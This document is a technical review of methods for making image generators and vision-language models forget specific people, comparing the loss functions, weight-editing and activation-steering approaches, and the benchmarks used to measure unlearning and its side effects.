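RAZOR and SLUG both edit the generator's text encoder. On a standard benchmark with Stable Diffusion 1.5, RAZOR removed 99.26% of target styles and 97.91% of target objects, compared with 86.29% and 75.43% for SLUG. For people, Ranjan and colleagues show only sample pictures of RAZOR's results, so there is no likeness score to compare with the table. After Cai and colleagues used SLUG to remove Elon Musk, prompts with his name produced electronic circuits. This removes his face, but it also lets users see that the model has been edited.

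### Damage to other faces

Erasing one face affects others because a generator draws all of them with much the same machinery. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures this effect with FID, which rises as an edited model's pictures differ more from the original model's. When the researchers erased Bruce Lee with an earlier method, AdaVD, the score was 13.11 for Tom Cruise and 6.68 for Marilyn Monroe. Their method, CARE, is designed to separate what is specific to the target from what all faces share, and it reduced these scores to 5.89 and 3.29. Pictures of Cruise also changed most when they erased Monroe with AdaVD, so the damage doesn't depend only on how much two people look alike.

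The choice of substitute also affects the result. *SELECT* (2025) picks a different substitute for each celebrity instead of always using "a person". With the erasure method SPEED, this raised a combined score for erasing the target and keeping the rest from 81.99 to 87.99 out of 100. With MACE, it lowered the score slightly, from 87.30 to 86.33, so a substitute that improves one method may not help another.

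Removing a person is especially difficult when someone else is in the picture. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested prompts for a target and another celebrity in the same image, and most existing methods either changed the whole picture or left the target recognisable. Removing one person from a video generator can also affect how it depicts others. In tests in *EraseSAE* (2026), after an earlier method was used to remove Donald Trump, a detector recognised him 3% of the time and the other four celebrities only 52.1% of the time.

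A low recognition score can also mean that the model has stopped drawing faces. Farashah and colleagues found a detectable face in only 66% to 74% of ESD's pictures of erased celebrities, so part of ESD's apparent success came from pictures without a detectable face. With their own method, TEA, at least 96.8% of the pictures still had a face.

### Getting the likeness back

Most of these methods break the link between a name and a likeness, but may leave the likeness in the model. In 2023, Pham and colleagues showed that edited generators could still draw erased concepts when given specially optimised inputs in place of the concepts' names.

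Newer methods resist this better, though not reliably. Gong and colleagues used six methods to erase a celebrity they call Ariana, then searched for inputs that would make the edited models generate her again. The detector recognised her in 89.5% of pictures from the unedited model, 65% from ESD, 43.5% from MACE and 36% from GRACE, which did best of the six.

TEA has the best results against one such attack. It retrains the text encoder against a second network, which is trained to distinguish prompts containing the celebrity's name from similar prompts without it. After about five seconds of training, the second network can hardly tell the two kinds of prompt apart by their vectors. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities, then tested an attack that optimises prompts using full access to the model. The attack succeeded on 92% of images with ESD, 38% with a more recent method called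 GLoCE, and 4% with TEA. The test used only 50 images, so TEA's 4% is two images, and the true rate could easily be above 10%.

TEA also does not change the part of the generator that draws the picture. Farashah and colleagues could therefore move text encoders they had edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 straight into FLUX, where the encoders removed much of the nudity without further training. But the original text encoders are freely available, and a user who put one back would presumably recover every celebrity that TEA had erased. The researchers did not run a relearning test or consider attackers who change the weights.

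Even if an edit removes a person perfectly from a generator, users with a handful of photographs can fine-tune it to draw that person again. With the right add-on, they can do this without any training. For SALMUBench, Selvas-Sala and colleagues used a generator to make about 100 images of each invented person from one reference face. After they discarded the poor images, the average similarity measured by a face-recognition network was 0.66 for pictures of the same person and 0.10 for pictures of different people. Because the people were invented, the generator could not have learned their faces beforehand.

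## How is a generative vision-language model trained to forget a person?

To remove Anna Berg from a generative vision-language model, a developer usually collects photographs of her, questions about them, and the answers the model should stop giving. The developer then trains the model on this forget set to make those answers less likely. The simplest methods come from text-only language models and differ only in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Later methods also choose which weights may change, and a few change no weights.

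### Running training backwards

Ordinary training raises the probability p that a model with weights θ gives the right answer a to a question q about an image I. Gradient ascent lowers that probability by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(a\mid I,q)\bigr]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the forget set. If the model answers "Munich" when asked where Berg lives, every training step makes "Munich" less likely.

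This loss has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their experiments on a text-only model, general performance soon fell to zero and the answers turned into gibberish.

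A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when to stop. Vision-language models have the same problem. When Lin and colleagues tried gradient ascent, it erased all ten celebrities' names. But when Sun and colleagues used it to remove five of their 60 invented people from a small model, recall of those people's attributes fell only from 98.57% to 94.76%.

### Protecting what the model knows about other people

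Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, to repair the damage to other people as it happens:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=L_{\text{GA}}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(a\mid I,q)\bigr]$$

A side effect is that the model goes on learning about the people in the retain set. KL-constrained forgetting tries to keep the model's answers about them as they were. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, p<sub>0</sub>:

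$$L_{\text{KL}}=L_{\text{GA}}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)\bigr]$$

The KL divergence D<sub>KL</sub> is zero when both versions give every possible answer the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more, so it penalises improvement as well as damage. Neither of these losses changes the forgetting term, which still has no lower limit.

### A push that fades

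Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the forgetting term. It adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(a\mid I,q)}{p_0(a\mid I,q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

As the answer becomes unlikely, the fraction approaches zero and so does the loss, which leaves little to gain from further training. Zhang and colleagues show that each example's effect on the weights equals its effect under gradient ascent multiplied by

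$$W=\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

Suppose the original model gives "Munich" a probability of 0.8, and β is 1. During training, the softmax function turns the model's raw score for "Munich" into a probability p. Gradient ascent pushes this score down with a gradient of size 1 − p, and NPO with a gradient of size W(1 − p).

| Probability of "Munich" | Push from gradient ascent | W | Push from NPO |
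|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent makes its largest updates when the model already gives the answer almost no probability, whereas NPO has nearly stopped updating the model by then. With a smaller β, NPO's updates shrink more slowly, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

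Ko and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B about invented people, chose 5% of them for it to forget, and compared all four losses. They used gradient ascent and NPO without a retain set.

| Loss | Correct about people to forget | Correct about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| Gradient difference | 54.0% | 87.9% |
| KL-constrained | 72.0% | 83.7% |
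| NPO | 60.0% | 73.5% |

Gradient difference raised the model's score on the other people above its original level, while the KL term kept it almost exactly at that level. Both also weakened the forgetting. NPO did less damage than gradient ascent, but it also removed less.

### Forgetting the face but keeping the name

A user can ask a text-only model about a person only in words, but can also show a vision-language model the person's face. *Single Image Unlearning* (2024) presented itself as the first attempt to make a vision-language model forget how to recognise something by sight. It fine-tuned the model on specially prepared data about the target, using a version of the KL term that masks part of the comparison.

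Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, object that this requires new fine-tuning data for each target. They also set a narrower goal, which is that the edited model should no longer connect Berg's face with any information about her but should still answer questions that give her name.

MMUnlearner starts from gradient difference and uses a mask to decide which weights the forgetting term may change. It estimates each weight's importance with Fisher information, the measure Ko and colleagues used to compare knowledge with vision. For weight j, the mask is

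$$m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F_j^{\text{target}}/F_j^{\text{preserve}}\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

F<sup>target</sup> is computed from questions about photographs of the person, and F<sup>preserve</sup> from text-only questions about the same person and questions about everyone else. The forgetting term can change a weight whose importance is 6 under F<sup>target</sup> and 2 under F<sup>preserve</sup>, but not one whose values are 2 and 5.

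Huo and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about invented people. In Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy on questions with pictures of the people to forget fell from 55.2% to 44.0%, while accuracy on text-only questions about them hardly changed (55.0% to 54.4%). Accuracy on pictures of other people stayed at 56.0%. The method is selective, but the edited model still correctly answered many of the questions it was supposed to fail, perhaps some of them by guessing.

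Sun and colleagues' tests of MMUnlearner show that its selectivity varies with the model. They allowed changes only in the language model and removed five people. In the 4-billion-parameter model, recall of the targets' attributes fell to 44.76%, while recall for other people stayed at 93.68%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, recall fell to 14.29% for the targets and 64.03% for other people.

If the model forgot only Berg's face, people could no longer use it to identify her on the street. But anyone who typed her name could still get the facts about her, so this would not be enough if she wanted the model to hold nothing about her.

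It is unclear whether the older losses also treat faces and names differently. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Huo and colleagues found that gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on picture questions about the targets and by 5.9 points on text-only questions, even though they trained only on pictures. Using the same model and benchmark, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern, in which gradient ascent removed answers to picture questions but left many answers to text-only ones. Huo and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, whereas Liu and colleagues also included written answers and fill-in-the-blank questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. A developer should test both picture and text-only questions after any edit.

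### Switching off neurons

Liu and colleagues' own method, MANU, involves no gradient training. It runs the model on the forget set and the retain set, scores every neuron in the MLP layers of the image encoder and language model, and sets the weights of the top-scoring neurons to zero. The score is a ratio:

$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{\text{importance of neuron } n \text{ on the forget set}}{\text{importance of neuron } n \text{ on the retain set}+\epsilon}$$

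Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Importance is the sum of four measures of how a neuron responds to questions with pictures and to text-only questions. One of them compares the average size of its activation in the two cases:

$$\frac{|\bar z_{\text{picture}}-\bar z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar z_{\text{picture}}+\bar z_{\text{text}}+\epsilon}$$

A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a neuron with averages of 2 and 2 scores zero. This measure therefore gives no importance to a neuron that responds equally to Berg's face and her name, even though that neuron would seem the obvious one to remove. Two of the other measures also count only the difference between pictures and text, so MANU may be better at finding neurons that specialise in one type of input than at finding neurons that link a face to a name.

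MANU performed poorly in two independent tests. Sun and colleagues tested it on three sizes of Qwen3-VL, and recall of the targets' attributes stayed at 98.57% on all three. Ko and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where correct answers about the people to forget fell from 84% to 46%, but those about other people also fell, from 83.4% to 45.7%. The two studies may have removed different shares of neurons. MANU did not single out the targets in either study, as one would expect if most neurons help represent many people.

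### Retraining the image encoder

*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that most methods are wrong to edit mainly the language model. A model trained this way may learn to avoid writing "Alex Ferguson" while its image encoder still recognizes his face. It might not name him when asked who is in a photograph, but still answer yes to "Is this Alex Ferguson?" The paper's method, HFRU, therefore changes only the image encoder, in two stages.

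To break the link between a person's photographs and their name, the encoder is trained on false descriptions. The original model first describes each photograph in the forget set, and the software then replaces the person's name in the description with a name from the retain set.

**Rewarding better answers.** The model then writes five answers to each question, and a reward r scores each one. For a person to forget, it subtracts points for every mention of the name and adds points for a correct but more general term. (For a dog the term might be "animal", and for a person it could be "man".) For other people, the reward is 1 if the answer contains the right name. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

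$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose two of the five answers name Ferguson and score −1, one is "I'm not sure" and scores 0, and two mention only "a man" and score 1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.89, so the values of A are −1.12, 0 and 1.12. Training then favours "a man" over both the name and the vague answer.

Jia and colleagues used a two-stage method to remove three of ten celebrities from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The original model named the three in 77.67% of their pictures, and the edited model in 0.33%. When the question supplied the right name and asked for confirmation, the share of answers that counted as forgotten rose from 1.33% to 96.33%. Invented answers made up 86.67% of the output after the first stage alone, but 1.34% after both. With the second stage alone, the model invented no answers, but only 50.33% of its answers to the confirmation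 questions counted as forgotten.

The edited model also named the other seven celebrities in 99.71% of their pictures, up from 80.57%. It had learned those seven better because their names earned rewards. This result doesn't show how the edit affected recognition of celebrities outside the group of ten. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks went from 59.92 to 60.47, so its general ability did not suffer.

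That last result is better than one would expect from other work. Ko and colleagues found that the encoder weights used for identity and for ordinary vision overlap heavily. When Huo and colleagues let MMUnlearner change only the encoder, accuracy on pictures of real celebrities fell from 47.4% to 38.3%. They attribute the drop to a lack of real-world data when building the encoder's mask. HFRU's second stage may do less harm because it keeps checking the model's answers about people the model should still recognise.

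HFRU leaves the language model unchanged, so facts stored under a typed name should survive. The reward depends only on the model's output text, so training could increase it by making the encoder represent identity information in a form that the language model cannot use, without removing the information. Jia and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the model's final layer and showed that the target's appearance changed after the edit, but these pictures are only examples, and they come from the layer closest to the output.

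### Does forgetting one person require data about others?

Most of these methods need a retain set. Ko and colleagues object that removal requests arrive after a developer has released the model, when a representative set of the original data may no longer be available. They add that a developer who keeps or rebuilds a collection of other people's faces and facts about them to honour one person's request creates the kind of privacy risk the request was meant to reduce.

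Their alternative, PAVA, takes everything it needs from the forget set. It applies NPO to questions about the person, but changes only the MLP layers where causal tracing found the largest effects for faces (seven of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). It also asks the original model about things that anyone can see in the same photographs, such as hair colour, clothing and background. The model's own answers to these visual questions, a<sub>0</sub>, then serve as an anchor:

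$$L_{\text{PAVA}}=L_{\text{NPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{visual}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(a_0\mid I,q)\bigr]$$

The edited model's output should no longer reveal where Berg lives, but it should still include that she is wearing a green coat. The constant λ sets the anchor's weight.

The method lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 84% to 36% on questions about the people to forget, and from 83.4% to 74.9% on questions about other people. Applying NPO only to the chosen layers improved both figures compared with applying it to the whole language model. Adding the anchor then allowed more forgetting, with a small loss of knowledge about other people.

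Unlike a retain set, the anchor also protects the model's answers about what is visible in the forgotten people's photographs. Ko and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5 with new questions about those photographs. At similar levels of forgetting, PAVA preserved the answers much better than gradient difference did, even though gradient difference had trained on other people's data.

PAVA's results were weaker in other settings. When Ko and colleagues removed 10% of the people instead of 5%, correct answers about them fell only from 89% to 73%. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, PAVA reduced correct answers about the people to forget from 80% to 62%, no better than plain NPO, though it preserved far more about other people (75.1% against 62.1%). Each result comes from one training run. In the main comparison, all scores for the people to forget are multiples of two, which suggests that the test had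 only about 50 questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

The case against retain sets is strongest when a company has downloaded someone else's model and never had the training data. The original developer often still has that data, or could use public figures or invented people. KL-constrained forgetting doesn't need correct answers, because it compares the model with its earlier version. In text-only tests, Zhang and colleagues found that a moderate amount of training on retain data brought the result of forgetting closer to that of retraining. They suspect it helps the model keep its normal sentence structure while it loses the facts.

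Working without a retain set also makes the model less accurate about people who did not ask to be forgotten. After PAVA's edit, the model gave about a tenth fewer correct answers about them. PAVA also still requires some private data. To build the forget set, the developer needs Berg's photographs and a list of the facts about her that the model should stop giving.

### Methods that leave the weights alone

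Some methods change the model's activations while it runs. SAUCE (Geng and Li, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to the target and then weakens them. To remove a feature completely, the software subtracts its direction, multiplied by its strength, from the activations. In the earlier example with the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), activations of (3, 4, 7) gave the feature a strength of 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) removes the feature for that picture and leaves (0, 0, 7).

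On the ten celebrities that Jia and colleagues used, SAUCE stopped the model from naming the three targets in 93.67% of their pictures, but 20.67% of the model's answers about them were invented. The model still named the other seven celebrities in 70.57% of their pictures. Its average score on the general benchmarks fell from 59.92 to 49.68, so weakening these features evidently affected more than the targets.

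Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models*, consider a different kind of request. Someone wants a model to forget their health and criminal records, but doesn't mind if it still knows their name and job. Their method, CAGUL, adds two small networks between the projector and the language model. For each question about a picture, it works as follows:

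1. A detector checks whether the picture shows someone who has asked for removal. If not, the model runs normally.
2. If it does, the software finds the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the words of the question. These tend to be unimportant parts of the picture.
3. The other network rewrites those tokens. Its training teaches it to make the language model refuse private questions and answer the rest.

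In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the software rewrote 200 of 6,404 visual tokens. For 40 invented people, the share of correct keywords in answers to private questions fell from 39.68% to 1.70%. For other questions about the same people, the share rose from 30.69% to 64.35%, probably because the added networks had trained on the answers. A written instruction to withhold private details failed, and the share of correct keywords in private answers rose to 54.40%.

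A model never trained on the private answers got 15.75% of those keywords right, presumably by guessing. CAGUL's score of 1.70% is well below that, which is evidence that something was removed.

SAUCE and CAGUL suppress knowledge without erasing it. The original weights still contain it, and anyone who has them can run the model without the added software. CAGUL changes only visual tokens, so a question that names Berg without including a picture would bypass it. CAGUL's detector also needs a record of her, as does a likeness opt-out that checks faces.

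Lin and colleagues warn that such methods often depend on the particular input. CAGUL's benchmark has one picture per person, so the results do not show whether the detector would recognise someone in a new photograph. For a company that hosts its own model, CAGUL could still filter more precisely than blocking every question about a person.

### What should the model say afterwards?

Most forgetting losses specify only what the model should not say. Ko and colleagues count an answer as a success if it is on topic but contains none of the right facts, such as "Zurich" instead of "Munich". After PAVA, 98% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers about the people to forget were on topic and 36% were correct, so at least 62% were on topic without the right fact. Huo and colleagues also present it as a success that their edited model called an architect a marine biologist. If these people were real, these edits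 would have replaced true statements about them with false ones.

Kim, Yang and Jung (2025), in *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied this problem with real celebrities. They first compared how LLaVA-1.6 responds to people it can and cannot name. Its answers about people it could name contained about four proper nouns on average and few colour words, while its answers about the others contained almost no proper nouns and described hair, clothes and background. Kim and colleagues argue that a model should respond to a forgotten person as it does to someone it cannot name.

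Their method, PUBG, asks the original model to describe each photograph as if seeing the person for the first time, without private details. It then trains the model to give that description, o, and uses gradient ascent on the private answer, a:

$$L_{\text{PUBG}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\bigl[\log p_\theta(a\mid I,q)-\log p_\theta(o\mid I,q)\bigr]$$

Kim and colleagues chose 25 celebrities that the model recognised and removed 5, 10 or 20 of them. They compared PUBG with gradient ascent, NPO, training on random answers about other people, and training on refusals, all with a retain term. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how one version of LLaVA-1.6 responded to new photographs of ten removed people. It also gives an example of each method's answer to a photograph of the singer Rihanna.

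| Method | Answer about Rihanna | Informative (5 is best) | Invented (5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Her name and career | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Gradient ascent | The word "known" repeated | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NPO | Nothing | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Random answers | A biography of Donald Trump | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Refusals | A polite refusal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PUBG | A description of her hair and make-up | 3.4 | 1.4 |

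Every method got perfect scores on the researchers' privacy measures for these ten people. Those scores depend on whether the answer contains biographical facts, so an empty reply scores as well as a good one. The privacy scores alone therefore give no reason to prefer PUBG to a model that repeats one word.

The effects also reached people who were not meant to be removed. The model trained on refusals scored 1.0 for informativeness on them too, because it had started refusing questions about everyone. NPO scored 1.6, even though it was designed to avoid collapse. Kim and colleagues trained it at three to five times the learning rate they used for gradient ascent, which may have cancelled out the effect of its gentler updates.

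The study is small, and it does not show that the model had lost the information. The researchers used one open-ended request for information about the person, not pointed questions such as "Is this Rihanna?" When they removed only five people, PUBG failed for one of them on new photographs. The informativeness scores measure how well an answer matches what is visible, not whether the model could still name the celebrities it was supposed to keep.

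A visual description also doesn't help when a user types "Where does Anna Berg live?" without a picture. Copying a retrained model would mean answering as that model does for any unknown name, but some models make up facts about unknown people. "I don't know" would be a better answer, as long as the model also gives it for other people it has never learned about. Otherwise, the answer would reveal that Berg had asked to be removed.

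## After unlearning, is the person gone or only some of the answers?

In most tests so far, unlearning has removed some of a model's answers about a person but left other ways to get the same information. Most of these tests use invented people, because researchers can control exactly what a model learns about them.

### Teach, unlearn, ask again

Researchers generate faces and profiles, fine-tune a model on questions about them, and check what it has learned. They then use an unlearning method to try to remove a few of the people, often 5%, and test the model again. For comparison, they can fine-tune another copy of the model on everyone except those people.

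Three benchmarks from late 2024 use this procedure. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIUBench, which pairs synthetic faces with health records and criminal histories. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that includes 153 real celebrities to check whether an edit damages knowledge of people outside the test. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) gave faces to 200 invented authors from an earlier text-only test.

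| Benchmark | Invented people | Pictures of each person | Questions about each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIUBench | 400 | 1 | 20, all with the picture |
| MLLMU-Bench | 500 | 1, plus a new pose for testing | 14, half with the picture and half text-only |
| CLEAR | 200 | About 19 | 20 text-only, plus a caption for each picture |

FIUBench shows why researchers need more than one measure of unlearning. Ma and colleagues counted how many key words from the right answers a model still gives. They also ran a membership inference test, which looks at the least likely words in an answer. If the model gives even those words a fairly high probability, it has probably seen the answer in training. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter version of LLaVA after it unlearned 20 people. Another model scored the quality of LLaVA's answers about everyone else.

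| Model | Key words still given | Membership score | Answer quality, other people (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the 20 people | 13.3% | 12.3 | 83.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.0% | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient difference | 18.9% | 12.6 | 37.1 |
| KL-constrained | 41.2% | 42.1 | 56.7 |
| Training on refusals | 6.9% | 64.2 | 33.6 |

Gradient ascent came close to the ideal for the 20 people but ruined the model's answers about the other 380. Training on refusals gave the fewest key words and by far the highest membership score. Ma and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is still in the model but hidden. That is plausible, but they say the membership test scores "the generated answer". If this means the model's own reply, a refusal given with high confidence would also score highly.

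MLLMU-Bench includes questions about real celebrities, which can show damage that a test on invented people alone would miss. When Liu and colleagues used gradient ascent on LLaVA-1.5-7B, its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions fell by a third for the people it was meant to forget (from 25.8% to 17.2%) and by half for the celebrities (from 17.4% to 8.7%), whom it was supposed to remember.

On CLEAR, there was little to remove. Dontsov and colleagues combined several measures into a score from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.35 on the people it was meant to forget, while a model that had never learned about those people scored 0.19. Four of the 11 unlearning methods cut this score to zero, but they also cut it to zero for the people the model was meant to keep. A separate measure compares each model's preferences between true and false answers with those of the model that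 had never learned about the people to forget. The original model scored 0.85 on this measure before unlearning, and no method improved on that. Huo and colleagues also warn that what models learn from CLEAR's pictures can be unstable, which makes the results of unlearning hard to predict.

### Did the models learn these people at all?

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* that much of the research on unlearning is undermined because a model can't forget something it never learned. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the profiles from FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench and found that it could reproduce few of the private details exactly. They then looked for signs of learning inside the model, using 20 real public figures, such as Donald Trump, for comparison.

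They first gave the model a picture and the words "The name of the person in the image is", and measured how likely it found the correct name. If the name has n tokens with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the inverse of a standard measure called perplexity (PPL) is their geometric mean:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PPL}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

For a name with four tokens and probabilities of 90%, 50%, 2% and 90%, the geometric mean is 30%. This average hides the third token's low probability, so the researchers also recorded the probability of the least likely tokens. The real people scored high on both measures. For invented people, the geometric mean averaged about 4% on FIUBench and 10% on MLLMU-Bench, and the least likely tokens had probabilities well below 1%.

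Kwon and colleagues also used causal tracing. Restoring certain layers clearly brought back the right name for a real person, but had only tiny or scattered effects for invented people. They take this to mean that the model had not stored the invented identities in its weights. The tracing result adds little to the evidence from likelihoods, though, because tracing measures how much of the right answer's probability returns, and there is hardly any to restore if that probability was close to zero at the start.

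The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers had checked that the model already knew all 20 public figures. Results for a private person like Anna Berg would probably be closer to those for the invented people. The researchers also prompted the model only for names, but the results of Ko and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned on faces and facts together may link a face to a town without going through the name.

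Other results support the objection for some models but not for others. Before unlearning, the LLaVA model that Liu and colleagues had taught correctly answered only 51.7% of MLLMU-Bench's multiple-choice questions about the people to forget. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a starting score of 39.2% on picture questions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After unlearning, that model's score on the people to keep rose from 37.7% to 58.2%, so it was evidently still learning about them.

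On the other hand, Ma and colleagues' two models scored 82 and 86 out of 100 on FIUBench after teaching, and Ko and colleagues' Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about invented people. Kwon and colleagues used a different model from those in either study, and probably different training settings. It seems safest to judge each experiment by how much its model knew before unlearning.

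### A benchmark that makes learning easier

Kwon and colleagues looked for the cause by teaching a model about one invented person at a time. Its answers became more accurate as the number of training questions rose from 20 to 200, although the model showed signs of overfitting at 180. Some questions supplied the name ("Given that this is Anna Berg, what is her address?"), while others gave only the picture. The model did best on both types when 70% of its training questions supplied the name.

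Their own benchmark, ReMem, therefore has only 20 invented people, but 100 pictures and 100 questions for each. Training on it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the private details from 13.3% to 91.5%. Accuracy was 81.3% when both the pictures and the wording were new.

The researchers then tried to remove four of the 20 people, and NPO removed the most. When questions supplied the name, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave 21.8% of the details about those four, but it gave only 50.5% of the details about the people it should have kept. With new pictures and wording, the figure for the four rose to 32.1%, so part of the forgetting applied only to the questions used in training. The 13-billion-parameter model was harder to edit and still gave 36.1% of the details after NPO.

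A model might stop giving an answer but still consider it more likely than the alternatives. Kwon and colleagues measure this with a score called Exposure. They take every value of an attribute in the dataset, such as all the jobs, and rank these candidates by how likely the model finds them for a given person. If A is the set of candidates and the true answer is a\*, then

$$\mathrm{Exposure}=\frac{|A|-\mathrm{rank}(a^*)}{|A|-1}\times 100$$

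Exposure is 100 if the true answer ranks first and 0 if it ranks last. If the true answer ranks third among 20 candidates, Exposure is 17/19 × 100, or 89.5.

Kwon and colleagues treat lower Exposure scores as better and interpret their results of 50 to 66 as a warning that the methods only mask the information. This seems wrong, because a model that had never heard of the person should score about 50. A random ranking puts the true answer in position 10.5 of 20 on average, which gives an Exposure of exactly 50. A score near 0 would be suspicious, because anyone could find the true answer by looking at the bottom of the list. The results tables also give no scores from before unlearning, so it is hard to tell how much the edits changed.

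An average Exposure near 50, the level expected by chance, can combine very high and very low scores. After the researchers trained the smaller model to prefer refusals, it still gave 42.1% of the details about the four people correctly, yet its Exposure was 54.9. If those details all ranked first, the rest must have averaged about 22, far below chance. This calculation is rough because the two scores come from differently worded prompts, but it suggests that the edit left some answers intact and pushed others to the bottom. Researchers could check this by publishing the full distribution of ranks.

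### Four ways to reach a person

IDUnlearn-Bench, the benchmark from Sun and colleagues that earlier sections have drawn on, covers more than direct questions. Each of its 60 invented people has about 24 images, including six of their face and four of their fingerprints, along with travel, bank, job and medical records. Some records exist in a second version with the name masked. Sun and colleagues taught each model with 10,050 direct questions and answers, then tested it with another 4,860 questions of four kinds:

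- Attribute questions give a name, face or fingerprint and ask for a fact.
- Identity questions give a fact or a record, sometimes a masked one, and ask whose it is.
- Binding questions show two pieces of evidence, such as two photographs or a face and a fingerprint, and ask whether they belong to the same person.
- Reconstruction questions combine clues, for example by asking for a friend of the person who has a particular job.

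The training data contained no binding, reconstruction or masked-record questions, and none that asked whom a fact was about. The study tested six models and seven families of unlearning methods, and most of the methods barely worked. After an attempt to remove five people from Qwen3-VL-8B with NPO, the model could still answer 97.14% of attribute questions about them, although NPO had removed the most in ReMem. A method's ranking on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

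MMUnlearner was more effective. The table shows what happened when it changed only the language model in Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Questions | Targets, before teaching | Targets, after teaching | Targets, after unlearning | Others, after teaching | Others, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 8.1% | 98.6% | 14.3% | 100% | 64.0% |
| Identity | 13.6% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| Binding | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 52.3% | 30.2% |
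| Reconstruction | 28.9% | 71.1% | 33.3% | 73.9% | 69.9% |

After unlearning, attribute recall fell from 98.57% to 14.29%, but the model became better at confirming that two pieces of evidence belonged to the same target, with binding rising from 65% to 77.5%. A test with only direct questions would miss this increase, and the removal would look nearly complete. Someone could use such a model to link an unlabelled photograph to a fingerprint or a medical record, even if the model no longer stated the facts in them.

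The rise in binding is less certain than it looks. The right answer was always yes, so a model that becomes more likely to answer yes to any question will score higher. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 binding questions before it was trained on these people. A general shift towards yes cannot explain the rise for the targets in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, because binding fell for everyone else. But that rise is only five more correct answers out of 40 questions about the five targets. The benchmark needs pairs from different people, so that a model cannot score well by always answering yes.

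### What should a successful removal score?

A model that was never taught about a person can still guess some of the answers, so a score of zero is the wrong target for unlearning. Sun and colleagues report reconstruction scores of 24% to 29% for the three Qwen3-VL models before teaching. For example, some questions ask how two people are related, and a model can guess "friend".

This changes how to interpret one of their main findings. They argue that reconstruction survives unlearning because its score usually stays above those for attributes and identity. But the 8-billion-parameter model's reconstruction score of 33.3% is only two correct answers above where it started. The evidence is much stronger for the 4-billion-parameter model, where MMUnlearner cut attribute recall to 44.8% but left reconstruction at 75.6%, up from 24.4% before teaching.

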